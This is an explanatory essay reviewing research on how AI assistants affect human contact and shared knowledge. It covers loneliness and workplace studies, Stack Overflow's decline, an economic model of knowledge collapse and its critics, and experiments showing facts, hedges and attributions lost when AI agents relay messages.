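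People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk for longer. Observational studies have the same problem. A year-long one, covered by Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, suggests that loneliness leads people to use chatbots and that using them then makes people lonelier.

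Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had one group chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, for ten minutes a day over 21 days, while another group played word games for the same amount of time. The researchers found no overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. Because both groups gave up the same amount of time, the trial could detect effects of talking to a chatbot, but not effects of the time it takes up. It also had only 183 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues reported.

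The most favourable results come from measurements taken soon after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot. The improvement was about as large as after talking to a person, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and daily chats over a week gave similar results. A chatbot may well cheer somebody up for an evening and still lead them to spend more time alone over a month.

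In a Canadian trial, university students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another student or keeping a journal. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) reports that only those who texted a student were less lonely at the end. They were also the most likely to continue afterwards. So the alternative to the chatbot in this trial was a new acquaintance who might stay in touch, but for most people on a given evening the alternative is more likely to be television.

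Only the French trial and the ChatGPT abstention experiment changed people's AI use and compared them with others who kept to their normal routines. In both, the group that used AI more had less contact with other people, which is fairly good evidence that assistants displace some of it. The companion trials are more informative about whether a chatbot can comfort people.

### Asking colleagues

At work, many people meet acquaintances who know different things, and somebody else often checks what they have done. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Staff now went first to the company's assistant, Claude, with questions they used to ask colleagues. Some said they had fewer chances to mentor others or work together, and one senior employee noticed that junior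 people came with questions less often.

The employees also described what Claude lacked. One said that it did not start out with everything the employee already knew about how the team's code worked. Ben brought this kind of local knowledge to lunch. But Anthropic's staff are among the heaviest users of AI anywhere, and the study relied on their own impressions. They were also describing their employer's product, though a company has little reason to invent this drawback.

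An experiment on intentions suggests that using AI makes people less interested in colleagues' feedback, especially when brainstorming. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 248 office workers read short scenarios in which they had done a task with or without AI, then rated how far they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. Their ratings averaged 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale when the scenario involved AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by checking a piece of work (0.26 points). The drops for finding information and seeking reassurance were smaller and not statistically significant.

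The result for checking matters most here, because a colleague who reads a draft may notice a mistake that its author would never have thought to ask about. Surprisingly, giving the imagined AI access to the company's internal documents made no significant difference overall. People were more willing to ask colleagues for help when those colleagues could see the AI conversation. Some explained that the colleague would already know the background and could see that they had tried. Participants were predicting what they would do in an invented office, and Chow and colleagues recruited only people who regularly used AI and did not distrust it.

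Records of what people did are more useful. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) uses two years of activity logs from 187,489 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and work on it together. In 2022 GitHub began giving developers who maintained its most popular projects free access to Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. It chose them using an undisclosed ranking with a cutoff. Developers just inside the cutoff should be much like those just outside it except for the free access, so comparing the two groups comes close to a randomised trial.

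Developers with free access spent a larger share of their activity on coding and a smaller share on managing projects, which includes answering reports of problems and reviewing other people's changes. They asked for reviews less often and did fewer themselves. They also worked in projects with 17 fewer peers, against a baseline of 22, but took part in about 15 more projects that were new to them. The effect on their access to new information was therefore mixed, since they had fewer people around them but came across more kinds of code.

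Something other than Copilot probably accounts for much of the 17-peer gap. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about 6 percentage points, to roughly 16%. If Copilot caused the whole gap and every user contributed equally to it, each user would have had to lose more than 100 peers (17 ÷ 0.16). That could happen only if Copilot users came from far bigger projects than the average developer. However, the researchers' checks found no sign that developers or GitHub had manipulated the ranking. Two of the five authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

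More recent evidence from open-source software also comes from project records. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that after developers adopted AI coding assistants, projects tended to have more active contributors and the work was spread more evenly among them, but a few people still did most of the communicating. Perhaps newcomers with an assistant can contribute without talking much to anyone. The paper compares projects before and after adoption, so other changes over the same period may partly explain the results.

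Surveys by companies that sell technology add little evidence. In one by the Adaptavist Group, a software firm, 32% of workers said they speak to colleagues less since they began using generative AI, according to HRreview's *ChatGPT at three is reshaping how work gets done*. But people are poor at remembering how often they used to talk to each other, and a firm that advises businesses on digital change benefits from publishing striking numbers about its effects.

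### Does AI free up time for people?

Zhao and colleagues found that people socialized more when they went two weeks without ChatGPT, while their working time did not change significantly. If the assistant's main effect were to free up time for other people by helping users finish work sooner, they should have socialized less without it.

Workers could still spend the time they save during the working day with colleagues. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), researchers gave an AI tool to half of 6,000 workers for six months. Those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email, a 25% cut, but did not spend significantly more or less time in meetings. They may have written the same emails faster, or they may have written to fewer people and so had less contact with others. Anthropic could not tell where its employees' saved time went either.

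An experiment by Büchsenschuss and colleagues, summarised by Innovative Human Capital, gives better support for the hopeful view. It covered 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology firm. Those who got an AI system with access to the firm's own knowledge became more central in its networks of collaboration and knowledge-sharing, which roughly means that more of the firm's contacts ran through them. This is probably because people with a better grasp of the firm's knowledge are more useful to talk to. Chow and colleagues also describe research in which frequent AI use at work was associated with loneliness, but made employees want company more and led them to help colleagues more. People who offer help may pass on what they know without being asked, as Ben did.

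So assistants don't inevitably reduce contact between people. The effect may depend on whether the assistant handles general questions or gives people a reason to talk to each other. But the evidence so far suggests that people don't automatically spend the time they save with others.

### Contact, news and corrections

All these studies measured contact, intentions or feelings, not whether people missed new information or whether mistakes lasted longer because nobody mentioned them.

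As with the Microsoft figures, less contact doesn't have to mean that people receive fewer corrections. The abstention experiment did not separate close friends from acquaintances in its results, so the extra interactions may have involved few bridges between groups. An engineer who asks an assistant about routine error messages instead of interrupting a colleague may also lose nothing if the answers are right, and the colleague might use the time to review something more important.

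Researchers could test whether corrections get lost. They might tell one department a harmless but useful fact, such as the name of a cheaper supplier, and give another department a document with the old supplier's price. If they gave assistants to some pairs of departments and not to others, they could compare how long the correction took to reach the second department. Ordinary workplaces seldom keep a record of who asked whom and who corrected them, but public question-and-answer websites do.

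## Stack Overflow: when public questions become private ones

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Its users have posted roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers since 2008, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Stack Overflow is the largest site in Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from mathematics to cryptocurrency. Most users are strangers, so their ties are even weaker than Ana and Ben's, but the site connects people who would otherwise never meet. It keeps a dated record of who asked, who answered and who objected.

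### How strangers correct an answer

Suppose a programmer called Leo asks how to count the days between two dates. Somebody tells him to divide the difference in seconds by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day. It works, so Leo marks the answer as accepted. A week later a stranger comments that the method can go wrong in spring, because the day the clocks go forward has only 23 hours. Other users vote for the comment, and somebody edits the answer. When another programmer asks the same question a year later, a user marks it as a duplicate and links to Leo's page. If the programming language later gains a built-in function for the job, anyone can add that too.

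Leo didn't know that clock changes mattered, so he didn't ask about them. The stranger brought them up anyway, as Ben did with the bottles. But the stranger's comment reaches everyone who later looks up the problem, while Ben's news reached one ward.

If Leo asks an assistant instead, he may well get a correct answer at once, with a warning about the clocks, partly because developers trained assistants on pages like this one. If the answer is wrong, no passing stranger will notice. Kim, Vitale and colleagues point out in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) that other users don't check private conversations with AI and can't search an archive of them. Leo may find the mistake himself, but the next person with the same problem won't learn from it unless the company uses the conversation to train a later model.

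Public correction has faults of its own. The asker decides which answer to accept, so an accepted answer has satisfied the asker but may still be wrong. Abdelaziz (2026), in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, cites research showing that insecure code from such sites has ended up in working software. Strangers can also be unwelcoming to beginners, while an assistant is more patient. PPC Land mentions a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes.

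### From 1.3 million questions a year to 109,000

Stack Overflow was already shrinking when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Users posted about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 and about 60,000 a week in 2022. Six months after the release, they were posting about 40,000 a week.

To estimate how much of this drop ChatGPT caused, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were programming sites for users in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled poorly. By the end of the six months, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to these sites, with an average fall of 15% over the whole period. The researchers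 treat 25% as a minimum, because ChatGPT probably drew some questions away from the comparison sites as well. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated that daily visits to Stack Overflow also fell, by about 12%.

The decline since then has been far larger. Users asked 1,336,266 questions in 2022, 788,512 in 2023, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025, according to counts PPC Land reports from the network's public database. In July 2026 they asked 1,442, compared with 207,204 in the busiest month, March 2014. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true decline is probably a little steeper.

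The earlier decline can't explain this. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, users would have asked about 817,000 questions in 2025, seven and a half times as many as they did. And 2020 was an unusually busy year, so the underlying decline was probably slower than 15% a year.

But ChatGPT may not account for the whole difference. In 2023 some of the site's moderators went on strike over its policy on AI-generated content. Kim and colleagues also describe a cycle in which people lose motivation to contribute as others leave, because they get less help and company in return. So some users may have left because others were leaving, rather than because an assistant had answered their questions.

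### Reddit's advice communities held up

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, counted posts in 26 Reddit communities where people look for practical information on subjects such as law, personal finance and computer trouble. Their control group was 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where a chatbot can't easily replace the other members. They compared the six months after ChatGPT's release with the same six months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The rise was not statistically significant, but the result rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

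They then ran the same comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. In a third kind of community, where people ask questions out of curiosity, posts fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release. The earlier comparisons showed that posts there had already been falling at about that rate for at least five years, so the drop is not clear evidence of an effect of AI.

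Ibrahim and Zaki argue that earlier studies may have mistaken old trends for effects of AI. The 25% estimate, for instance, includes the effects of anything else that happened to Stack Overflow but not to the four comparison sites. Their criticism of the early figures is fair, but a fall of 92% in three years is much too steep for an old trend to explain.

Reddit's numbers could have held steady even as people wrote less, if AI was writing some of the posts. Detection software suggested that by 2024–25 the share of AI-written posts had grown by only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. It found no extra growth in AI-written replies, though it could barely recognise replies from some of the models tested.

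So assistants don't empty every place where strangers help each other. Perhaps programmers switched sooner because they can test an assistant's answer by running it, or because Stack Overflow's strict moderation gave them more reason to leave. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

### Which questions and which people left

The decline would be less worrying if assistants had taken over the routine questions and left experts more time for the ones that need them. Kim and colleagues summarise earlier research consistent with this, which found that questions and answers became longer and more complex while people took simpler problems to assistants.

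*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same shift in difficulty. The researchers had an AI model grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, posted between 2020 and 2025. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The site also lost a larger share of its questions on common topics, such as loops, than on rare ones, such as specialised databases. Assistants had more text to learn from on the common topics. The researchers had no comparison site, but they found no similar shift in topics between 2019 and 2022.

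These are shares of a total that fell sharply. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions fell by nearly 90%, from about 17,000 in an average month of 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025, and basic questions fell by more than 99%, from about 37,000 to about 220.

Early data also suggest that Stack Overflow lost good questions as well as poor ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts received about the same number of votes on average as before. If mostly bad posts had disappeared, that average should have risen. Beginners and experts cut back on posting by similar amounts.

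Kim and colleagues looked more closely at the most active users, about 5% of the total, during the first year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly asked questions now asked fewer and answered more. Their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. People who had mostly answered now answered less, though askers accepted more of what they wrote. They asked as many questions as before, increasingly about new topics. The study compared users before and after the release without a control group, so it can't rule out other causes. But if its findings are right, the people best able to spot a mistake were writing less, while some of the new answers may have come from an assistant.

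*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) reports that wording typical of AI became more common in answers on Stack Exchange sites with a lot of code. Part of the rise came from people who had posted there all along. Someone who doubts an assistant's answer and goes to one of these sites for a human opinion may therefore get the assistant's opinion again. Moderators could delete answers they suspected came from AI, but they would not have caught them all.

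### Ten years of Ethereum Stack Exchange

Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site in the network, shows what happened to the questions people still asked. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency platform that runs programs called smart contracts. These often control money and are hard to change once published, so a mistake can be very expensive. Abdelaziz analysed all 54,637 questions on the site from 2016 to 2025.

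| Year | Questions | Received an answer | Answered questions with an accepted answer | Median wait for a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,014 | 87.5% | 59.7% | 2.32 hours |
| 2018 | 10,392 | 86.0% | 48.4% | 1.36 hours |
| 2020 | 3,742 | 78.7% | 50.4% | 2.64 hours |
| 2022 | 8,316 | 81.9% | 40.2% | 3.35 hours |
| 2023 | 4,988 | 80.9% | 37.8% | 5.08 hours |
| 2024 | 2,411 | 79.8% | 37.5% | 8.43 hours |
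| 2025 | 873 | 69.0% | 35.2% | 12.83 hours |

After 2022, the number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell by nearly 90%, and the typical wait for an answer almost quadrupled. The wait time covers only answered questions, and by 2025 almost a third received no answer. Longer waits also make AI assistants, which reply in seconds, more attractive.

However, the site's experts had begun to leave before ChatGPT arrived. Users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts. In 2020 users with at least 10,000 points wrote 53.5% of accepted answers, but by 2022 they wrote only 10.9%. The share of answered questions with an accepted answer also fell more before 2022 than after. The number of questions also depends on the cryptocurrency market. It fell by 64% during the downturn of 2018–2020, and another downturn began in 2022. Abdelaziz concludes that the site's records alone can't separate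 the effect of assistants from that of the market.

The acceptance rate on Stack Overflow fell by 9.40 percentage points between 2016–2022 and 2023–2025. If it fell because assistants had taken the easy subjects, the remaining questions should be mostly on subjects where people had always struggled to get an acceptable answer. Abdelaziz tested this by sorting the questions into 22 topics and recalculating the later rate as if the mix of topics had not changed. The rate would still have fallen by 9.32 points, so the change in topics explains almost none of the fall. But the test would miss a shift toward harder questions within a topic.

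The later questions were also better documented. For example, 15.1% quoted an error message, up from 10.2%. Such questions usually do slightly better, yet acceptance kept falling. A shift towards askers with little reputation may explain up to 59% of the fall, but that is probably too high, because recent members have had less time to earn points. Some askers may have solved the problem elsewhere and never come back to accept an answer.

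Easy questions did go first, which fits the comforting reading. But that reading doesn't explain why so many hard questions went too, or why people still asking on the Ethereum site waited longer for help.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's readers can correct its articles, so an article that loses readers may also keep its errors for longer. The problem is older than chatbots. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a "paradox of re-use", in which Google's summaries draw on Wikipedia and give people less reason to visit it.

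Kim and colleagues describe research in which views and edits fell more for Wikipedia articles that closely overlapped with what ChatGPT would write on the subject than for other articles. This comparison is a good design because anything that affects the whole of Wikipedia affects both groups. In 2025, Lyu and colleagues found effects on contributions that Ibrahim and Zaki describe as "bounded", so Wikipedia doesn't seem to have suffered anything like Stack Overflow's collapse. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year. Total visits rose because automated programs that collect text more than made up for the loss, but those programs don't fix mistakes.

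### The knowledge-collapse model

The economics paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore where a decline like Stack Overflow's could lead if it happened to learning in general. In the model, people learn for their own purposes and, in doing so, add to what everyone knows.

The model includes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everybody, such as how a disease works or how a programming language handles dates. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as this patient's symptoms or the bug in Leo's program. A good decision needs both, because a precise report of a patient's symptoms is little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

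The same effort can produce both knowledge specific to one person's problem and general knowledge that is useful to others. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug does it to fix her own system, but she also learns something that would help others if she wrote it up. Each person adds very little to general knowledge, and most of the benefit goes to other people, so nobody takes it into account when deciding how hard to work.

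The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is high when people's estimates tend to be close to the truth. A person's context-specific knowledge *Y* has three sources:

*Y* = *p* + *ae* + *A*

Here *p* is what the person knows at the start, *e* is effort, *a* is how much each unit of effort reveals about the person's own situation, and *A* is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Advice and effort add to the same total, so advice can replace effort.

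General knowledge *X* changes from one period to the next:

next *X* = 1 / (*D* + 1 / (*X* + *bNe*))

*N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *b* is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool, and *D* is how fast the world changes. New diseases appear and programming languages get new versions, so old knowledge loses value unless people keep adding to it.

Suppose that *D* is 0.1, *X* is 5 and people's efforts add 5 units per period. The next *X* is 1 / (0.1 + 1/10) = 5, so general knowledge holds steady. If AI advice leads people to halve their effort, they add only 2.5 units, and the next *X* is 1 / (0.1 + 1/7.5), or about 4.3. If effort stayed at that level, *X* would eventually settle at about 3.9, so halving effort would reduce general knowledge by only about a fifth.

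But in the model effort doesn't stay at the new level. In its simplest version, people succeed only if they are right about both the general facts and their own situation. They choose the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it gains them:

*G*(*X*) × *a* × *g*(*Y*) = *e*^(*α* − 1)

*G*(*X*) is the chance of being right about the general facts. *g*(*Y*) is how much a little more context-specific knowledge raises the chance of being right about one's own situation, and it shrinks as *Y* grows. The number *α* is greater than 1 and sets how quickly effort becomes tiring. Better AI advice raises *Y*, so people gain less from extra effort and make less of it. General knowledge then falls, which lowers *G*(*X*) and makes effort even less worthwhile.

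### When the decline feeds on itself

Whether this spiral stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for extra effort falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, and in the model it equals 1/(*α* − 1). At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in that reward leads people to cut effort by about a third.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that the tipping point is an elasticity of 4. When general knowledge is very low, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people actually make is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If *X* falls to a hundredth of its former value, the effort needed falls to a ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only to a hundredth, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to a millionth, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards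 zero. The economists call this end state knowledge collapse. People may still get excellent advice about their own situation but no longer know enough to use it.

If the elasticity is above 4 and AI advice is not too accurate, a society can end up in one of two lasting states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. Which one it reaches depends on whether it starts with general knowledge above a threshold. More accurate AI raises the threshold and lowers the amount of knowledge in the better state. At some level of accuracy the threshold meets that amount, the better state disappears, and every society in the model ends up with no general knowledge. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but societies do not get stuck with none.

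### How better advice can leave people worse off

More accurate AI advice can leave people worse off, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without AI, people are right about the general facts 90% of the time and about their own situation 60% of the time, so they succeed in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of decisions. With fairly accurate AI, the figures become 80% and 85%, and success rises to 68%. With extremely accurate AI, they become 50% and 98%, and success drops to 49%.

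Once people are right about their own situation most of the time, better advice can add little, but each further loss of general knowledge does more damage than the last. In the model, welfare, which includes the effort people save, therefore peaks at some level of accuracy and falls beyond it, even when the elasticity is below 4. Each person is still right to use the most accurate advice available, because giving it up alone would barely change what everyone knows.

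Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that pooling human knowledge better, which means raising *N*, always helps, and that regulators should limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding noise to it. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, regulators would first suppress AI advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then allow advice up to the best level of accuracy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the suppression phase a "temporary moratorium" and gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of good pooling. Stack Overflow was one of the best examples, so its decline would do harm in the model both because people add less and because what they still learn reaches fewer others.

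### Objections to the model

People in the model live for one period, all make the same choice, and learn only for their own benefit. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out people whose main purpose is to look after knowledge and pass it on. Anthropologists have argued that grandmothers played this role in human evolution by using decades of experience to help others survive. AI advice gives such people no reason to stop, because they weren't working for their own benefit. If even a few of them keep adding to general knowledge, it can't fall to zero.

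Mathematically this is correct, and Acemoglu and colleagues get the same result when they let AI systems generate some new general knowledge. But a small contribution only raises general knowledge from zero to a low level. The people who mostly answered questions on Stack Overflow resemble Robbins's grandmothers, and they wrote fewer answers after ChatGPT's release. Perhaps they were as willing as ever but had fewer questions to answer. Experts who are willing to help still need people to ask them questions, or some other way to find out who is wrong.

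Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that the model's result depends on the elasticity of effort, meaning how much less people try to learn when a machine answers well. The model's authors did not measure it. Doctors and engineers keep learning because they have licences and reputations to protect, and many are curious. The elasticity may be high for somebody who just wants a spreadsheet to work and low for a surgeon, so one number can't describe a whole society.

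They also dispute the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has added a great deal to what biologists know. An assistant can also help a programmer turn a one-off fix into instructions for others. The original paper allows for some of this in its extensions and finds that its main results still hold if these effects are weak enough. But AI has already contributed to biology and mathematics, so the model's defenders need to show that the effects are that weak.

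Kallel and El Louadi add that a model with two fixed kinds of knowledge leaves out new skills, such as judging what a machine has written. They also point out that people have raised similar alarms before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. They concede that writing only stored people's reasoning, whereas an assistant can do the reasoning for them.

The proposed limit on accuracy is the weakest part. No company wants to make its product worse, and regulators in different countries would struggle to agree on how to measure accuracy. The limit would also cause mistakes today to prevent ignorance later. Ana might get the wrong dose from a deliberately noisy assistant so that future nurses would have a reason to study pharmacology. Better pooling doesn't require such mistakes, and Kallel and El Louadi prefer it too. In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition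 and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer wants public institutions that reward people for checking claims, because he thinks markets pay for prediction and neglect verification.

### Fewer posts or less knowledge?

Stack Overflow's decline fits one link in the model, that people contribute less in public when they can get good answers in private. It also fits that the decline was steepest in widely used programming languages, where ChatGPT had the most material to learn from. Reddit's advice communities fit less well because they held steady.

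But posting a question can save people the effort of learning. Leo could have worked out the date problem himself, but he asked strangers instead. A fall in questions may therefore mean that people have switched from one shortcut to another. The drop in answers from experienced users is closer to what the model describes. However, nobody has used these data to estimate the elasticity of effort, so we can't tell from them which side of the tipping point programmers are on.

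The data also don't show that programmers know less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. In that case much of the knowledge still exists, but strangers can't find or check it. The company that runs the assistant may still be able to do so. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that an assistant's owner also owns what users teach it and could use that to improve its next model, while competitors and the public get nothing. Leo's correction might then reach other people, but only through that company's product and without the discussion that would let them judge it.

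The model's boldest prediction is that AI advice will get worse where people stop contributing. Coding assistants have kept improving while Stack Overflow emptied, which is some evidence against the prediction. It is not strong evidence, because the harm could take years to appear and programming is an unusually favourable case. An AI system can run a program to see whether it works, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can produce new knowledge where a machine can check the result. Running a program won't reveal local facts such as the hospital's change of supplier.

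## Messages passed from assistant to assistant: what gets lost

Local facts like this still have to come from people, and assistants now handle many of the messages that carry them. Suppose Ben mentions the new bottles in a long email about stock changes. His assistant tidies up the email at his request, and Ana's assistant then shortens it for her, so Ben doesn't know what Ana read.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested such relays with an AI version of the telephone game, in which players whisper a message down a line and compare the last version with the first. They tracked what happened to facts, doubts, arguments and emotions, then showed some of the results to people.

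### A library story retold a hundred times

One experiment used an invented 195-word news story. In the story, Riverside's city council votes 6–3 to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries by September 2026. Robert Tran, a councilman who voted against the plan, calls the timetable unrealistic and expects the cost to rise, pointing to a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. In a survey, 62% of residents support the plan.

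Ghafouri and Ferrara gave the story to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with the instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". Each following agent was a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the previous message and got the same instruction. After 100 steps, the model rewrote the last message for a human reader. Because the model words things differently each time, the researchers ran the whole chain 100 times and averaged the results.

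On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details reached the end. Most of the others disappeared within 20 steps, after which the text stayed at about 50 words and changed little. The final rewrite restored none of the lost details because the model had only the last message to work from.

| Kind of detail | Example | Survived 100 steps | Steps until half had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% | More than 100 |
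| Money and quantities | $4.7 million | Over 50% | More than 100 |
| Dates | September 2026 | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote | 6–3 | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| Quotations and percentages | Tran on "cost overruns" | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims and hedges | The budget is "likely to increase" | Under 25% | 1 |

The ranking is based on very few examples. The story had one place name, which was also its subject, and only two quotations, two hedges and three claims. Another story might produce a different order.

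Much of the loss also comes from the word limit, because nobody can fit 26 details into 50 words. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not compare the chains with a single 50-word summary of the original, so their experiment can't show how much of the loss came from repeated retelling. It is better evidence of which details the model drops first.

### Who doubted the timetable?

The researchers then recruited about 200 people and gave each either the original story or one relayed version. The relayed version keeps the cost, the vote, the completion date and the 62% support, but leaves out Tran. It has work starting in January 2024, although the original gives no year. It also includes a warning of budget overruns of "up to 40%".

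In the original, the parks project had gone 40% over budget. The model had turned Tran's evidence into a forecast for the libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that chains delete information rather than replace it, but their own example shows that the chains sometimes do both.

On average, people who read the original answered 3.24 of four factual questions correctly, and those who read the relayed version answered 1.69. Almost all of the difference came from two questions, about the number of new jobs and who had doubted the timetable. The relayed version contained neither answer, so the drop mostly reflects what the text left out, not how carefully people read it. Only 1% of its readers named Tran as the person who had doubted the timetable. The question offered three names, and these readers had seen only the mayor's, so many may have attributed Tran's objection to her, though she planned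 to sign the measure.

Readers did notice that the relayed version told them less. Their support for the project was about the same.

Tran may be wrong about the libraries, but somebody who reads the original can look up the parks project or ask him why he thinks the two are alike. A mistake in the figure is harder to catch for a reader who sees only "overruns of up to 40%", because they don't know what to look up or whom to ask.

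Names also help people count sources. Suppose two neighbours each forward a message warning that the libraries will go over budget. If both messages started with Tran, they are one person's opinion, but without his name they look like two. Centola and Macy argued that people often want to hear from several separate sources before they act. A relay that drops names can also leave readers unable to tell when several people really did object.

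Ben's news about the bottles would probably survive if it were the main point of his email, because the model tended to keep central facts and quantities. In a long email about stock changes, it would be a side issue, like Tran's objection in the library story, and might be among the first details dropped.

### The same tone for findings and guesses

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called the link "speculative" and the most confident called it "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, the model had moved them all close to 4.4.

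An assistant that softens the messages it passes on improves the absurdly confident ones, but it also makes guesses and well-tested findings sound alike. Readers use hedges to see where the author is unsure, and so where a check is most worthwhile.

Some participants read a cautious original and others read its relayed version. Those who read the relayed version rated it as more credible and trustworthy. They were also more willing to share it, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The odd wording of the originals could explain some of this. The cautious one described sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", a phrase few real authors would use.

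But the relayed version attributed its conclusion to "recent research" and said that people make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. The original mentioned only "scattered observations" and the possibility that people's preferences might shift. Readers therefore put more trust in a text whose main evidence the model had apparently added.

Similarly, a text that set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data kept an average of 0.91 of them. A view counted as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so a good paraphrase could count as a loss. The share of texts that mentioned any trade-off fell from 100% to 59%.

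The model also tended to turn people's views into lists of factors to balance. The version participants read lists three numbered trade-offs and doesn't mention anyone who disagrees. Its readers were slightly less interested in discussing the issue with someone who saw it differently. The researchers measured only what people said they would like to do, but the lower interest matters here because people discover many mistakes in such conversations.

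### Arguments that few people think of

In another experiment, each text contained four arguments about a political question, two for and two against. One question was whether to allow apartment buildings in areas reserved for single-family houses. Following the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, Ghafouri and Ferrara called an argument strong if it comes readily to mind and seems relevant to most people. High housing costs were a strong argument for the change, while lower car emissions were a weak one, because people have to work out how apartments would reduce driving.

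After 100 steps, the texts still contained 25% of the key terms from the strong arguments and 14% of those from the weak ones. Arguments for and against survived about equally, so the chains showed little political bias.

Weak arguments were better preserved when assistants passed them on alone. The one about emissions kept 34% of its key terms by itself, but only 14% when it shared a text with the other three. Across all eight arguments, sharing a text seemed to hurt the weak ones more than the strong ones, but with so few arguments the difference was not statistically significant.

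"Weak" here means that people find an argument unpersuasive, but an argument that persuades nobody may still be correct. No nurse on the ward would have thought of a change of supplier as a reason to doubt the chart. Assistants that favour familiar considerations when they relay messages may therefore leave out what the reader needs.

A relayed message can also mention an argument but leave out the reasoning behind it. The relayed version of a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker lists all four considerations as a "four-pillar framework" but gives no reasons for any of them. Its readers rated it two points lower for fairness than the original on a seven-point scale. They were about as likely as readers of the original to support hosting the speaker, but less sure of their position.

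### Worry turned into hope

The final step, from the model to a human reader, mattered most for emotions. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each with a different emotion. After 100 steps, an AI judge still classed 96% of the anxious posts as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry, but only 4% of the disgusted ones as disgusted.

Then the model rewrote the posts for a human reader. The share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry posts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%. Most of the posts that changed read as hopeful instead. Some of these may have been merely neutral, because the judge had to pick one of five emotions and "neutral" was not an option. But the anxious posts also went from clearly negative to slightly positive on a separate scale, which suggests a real change.

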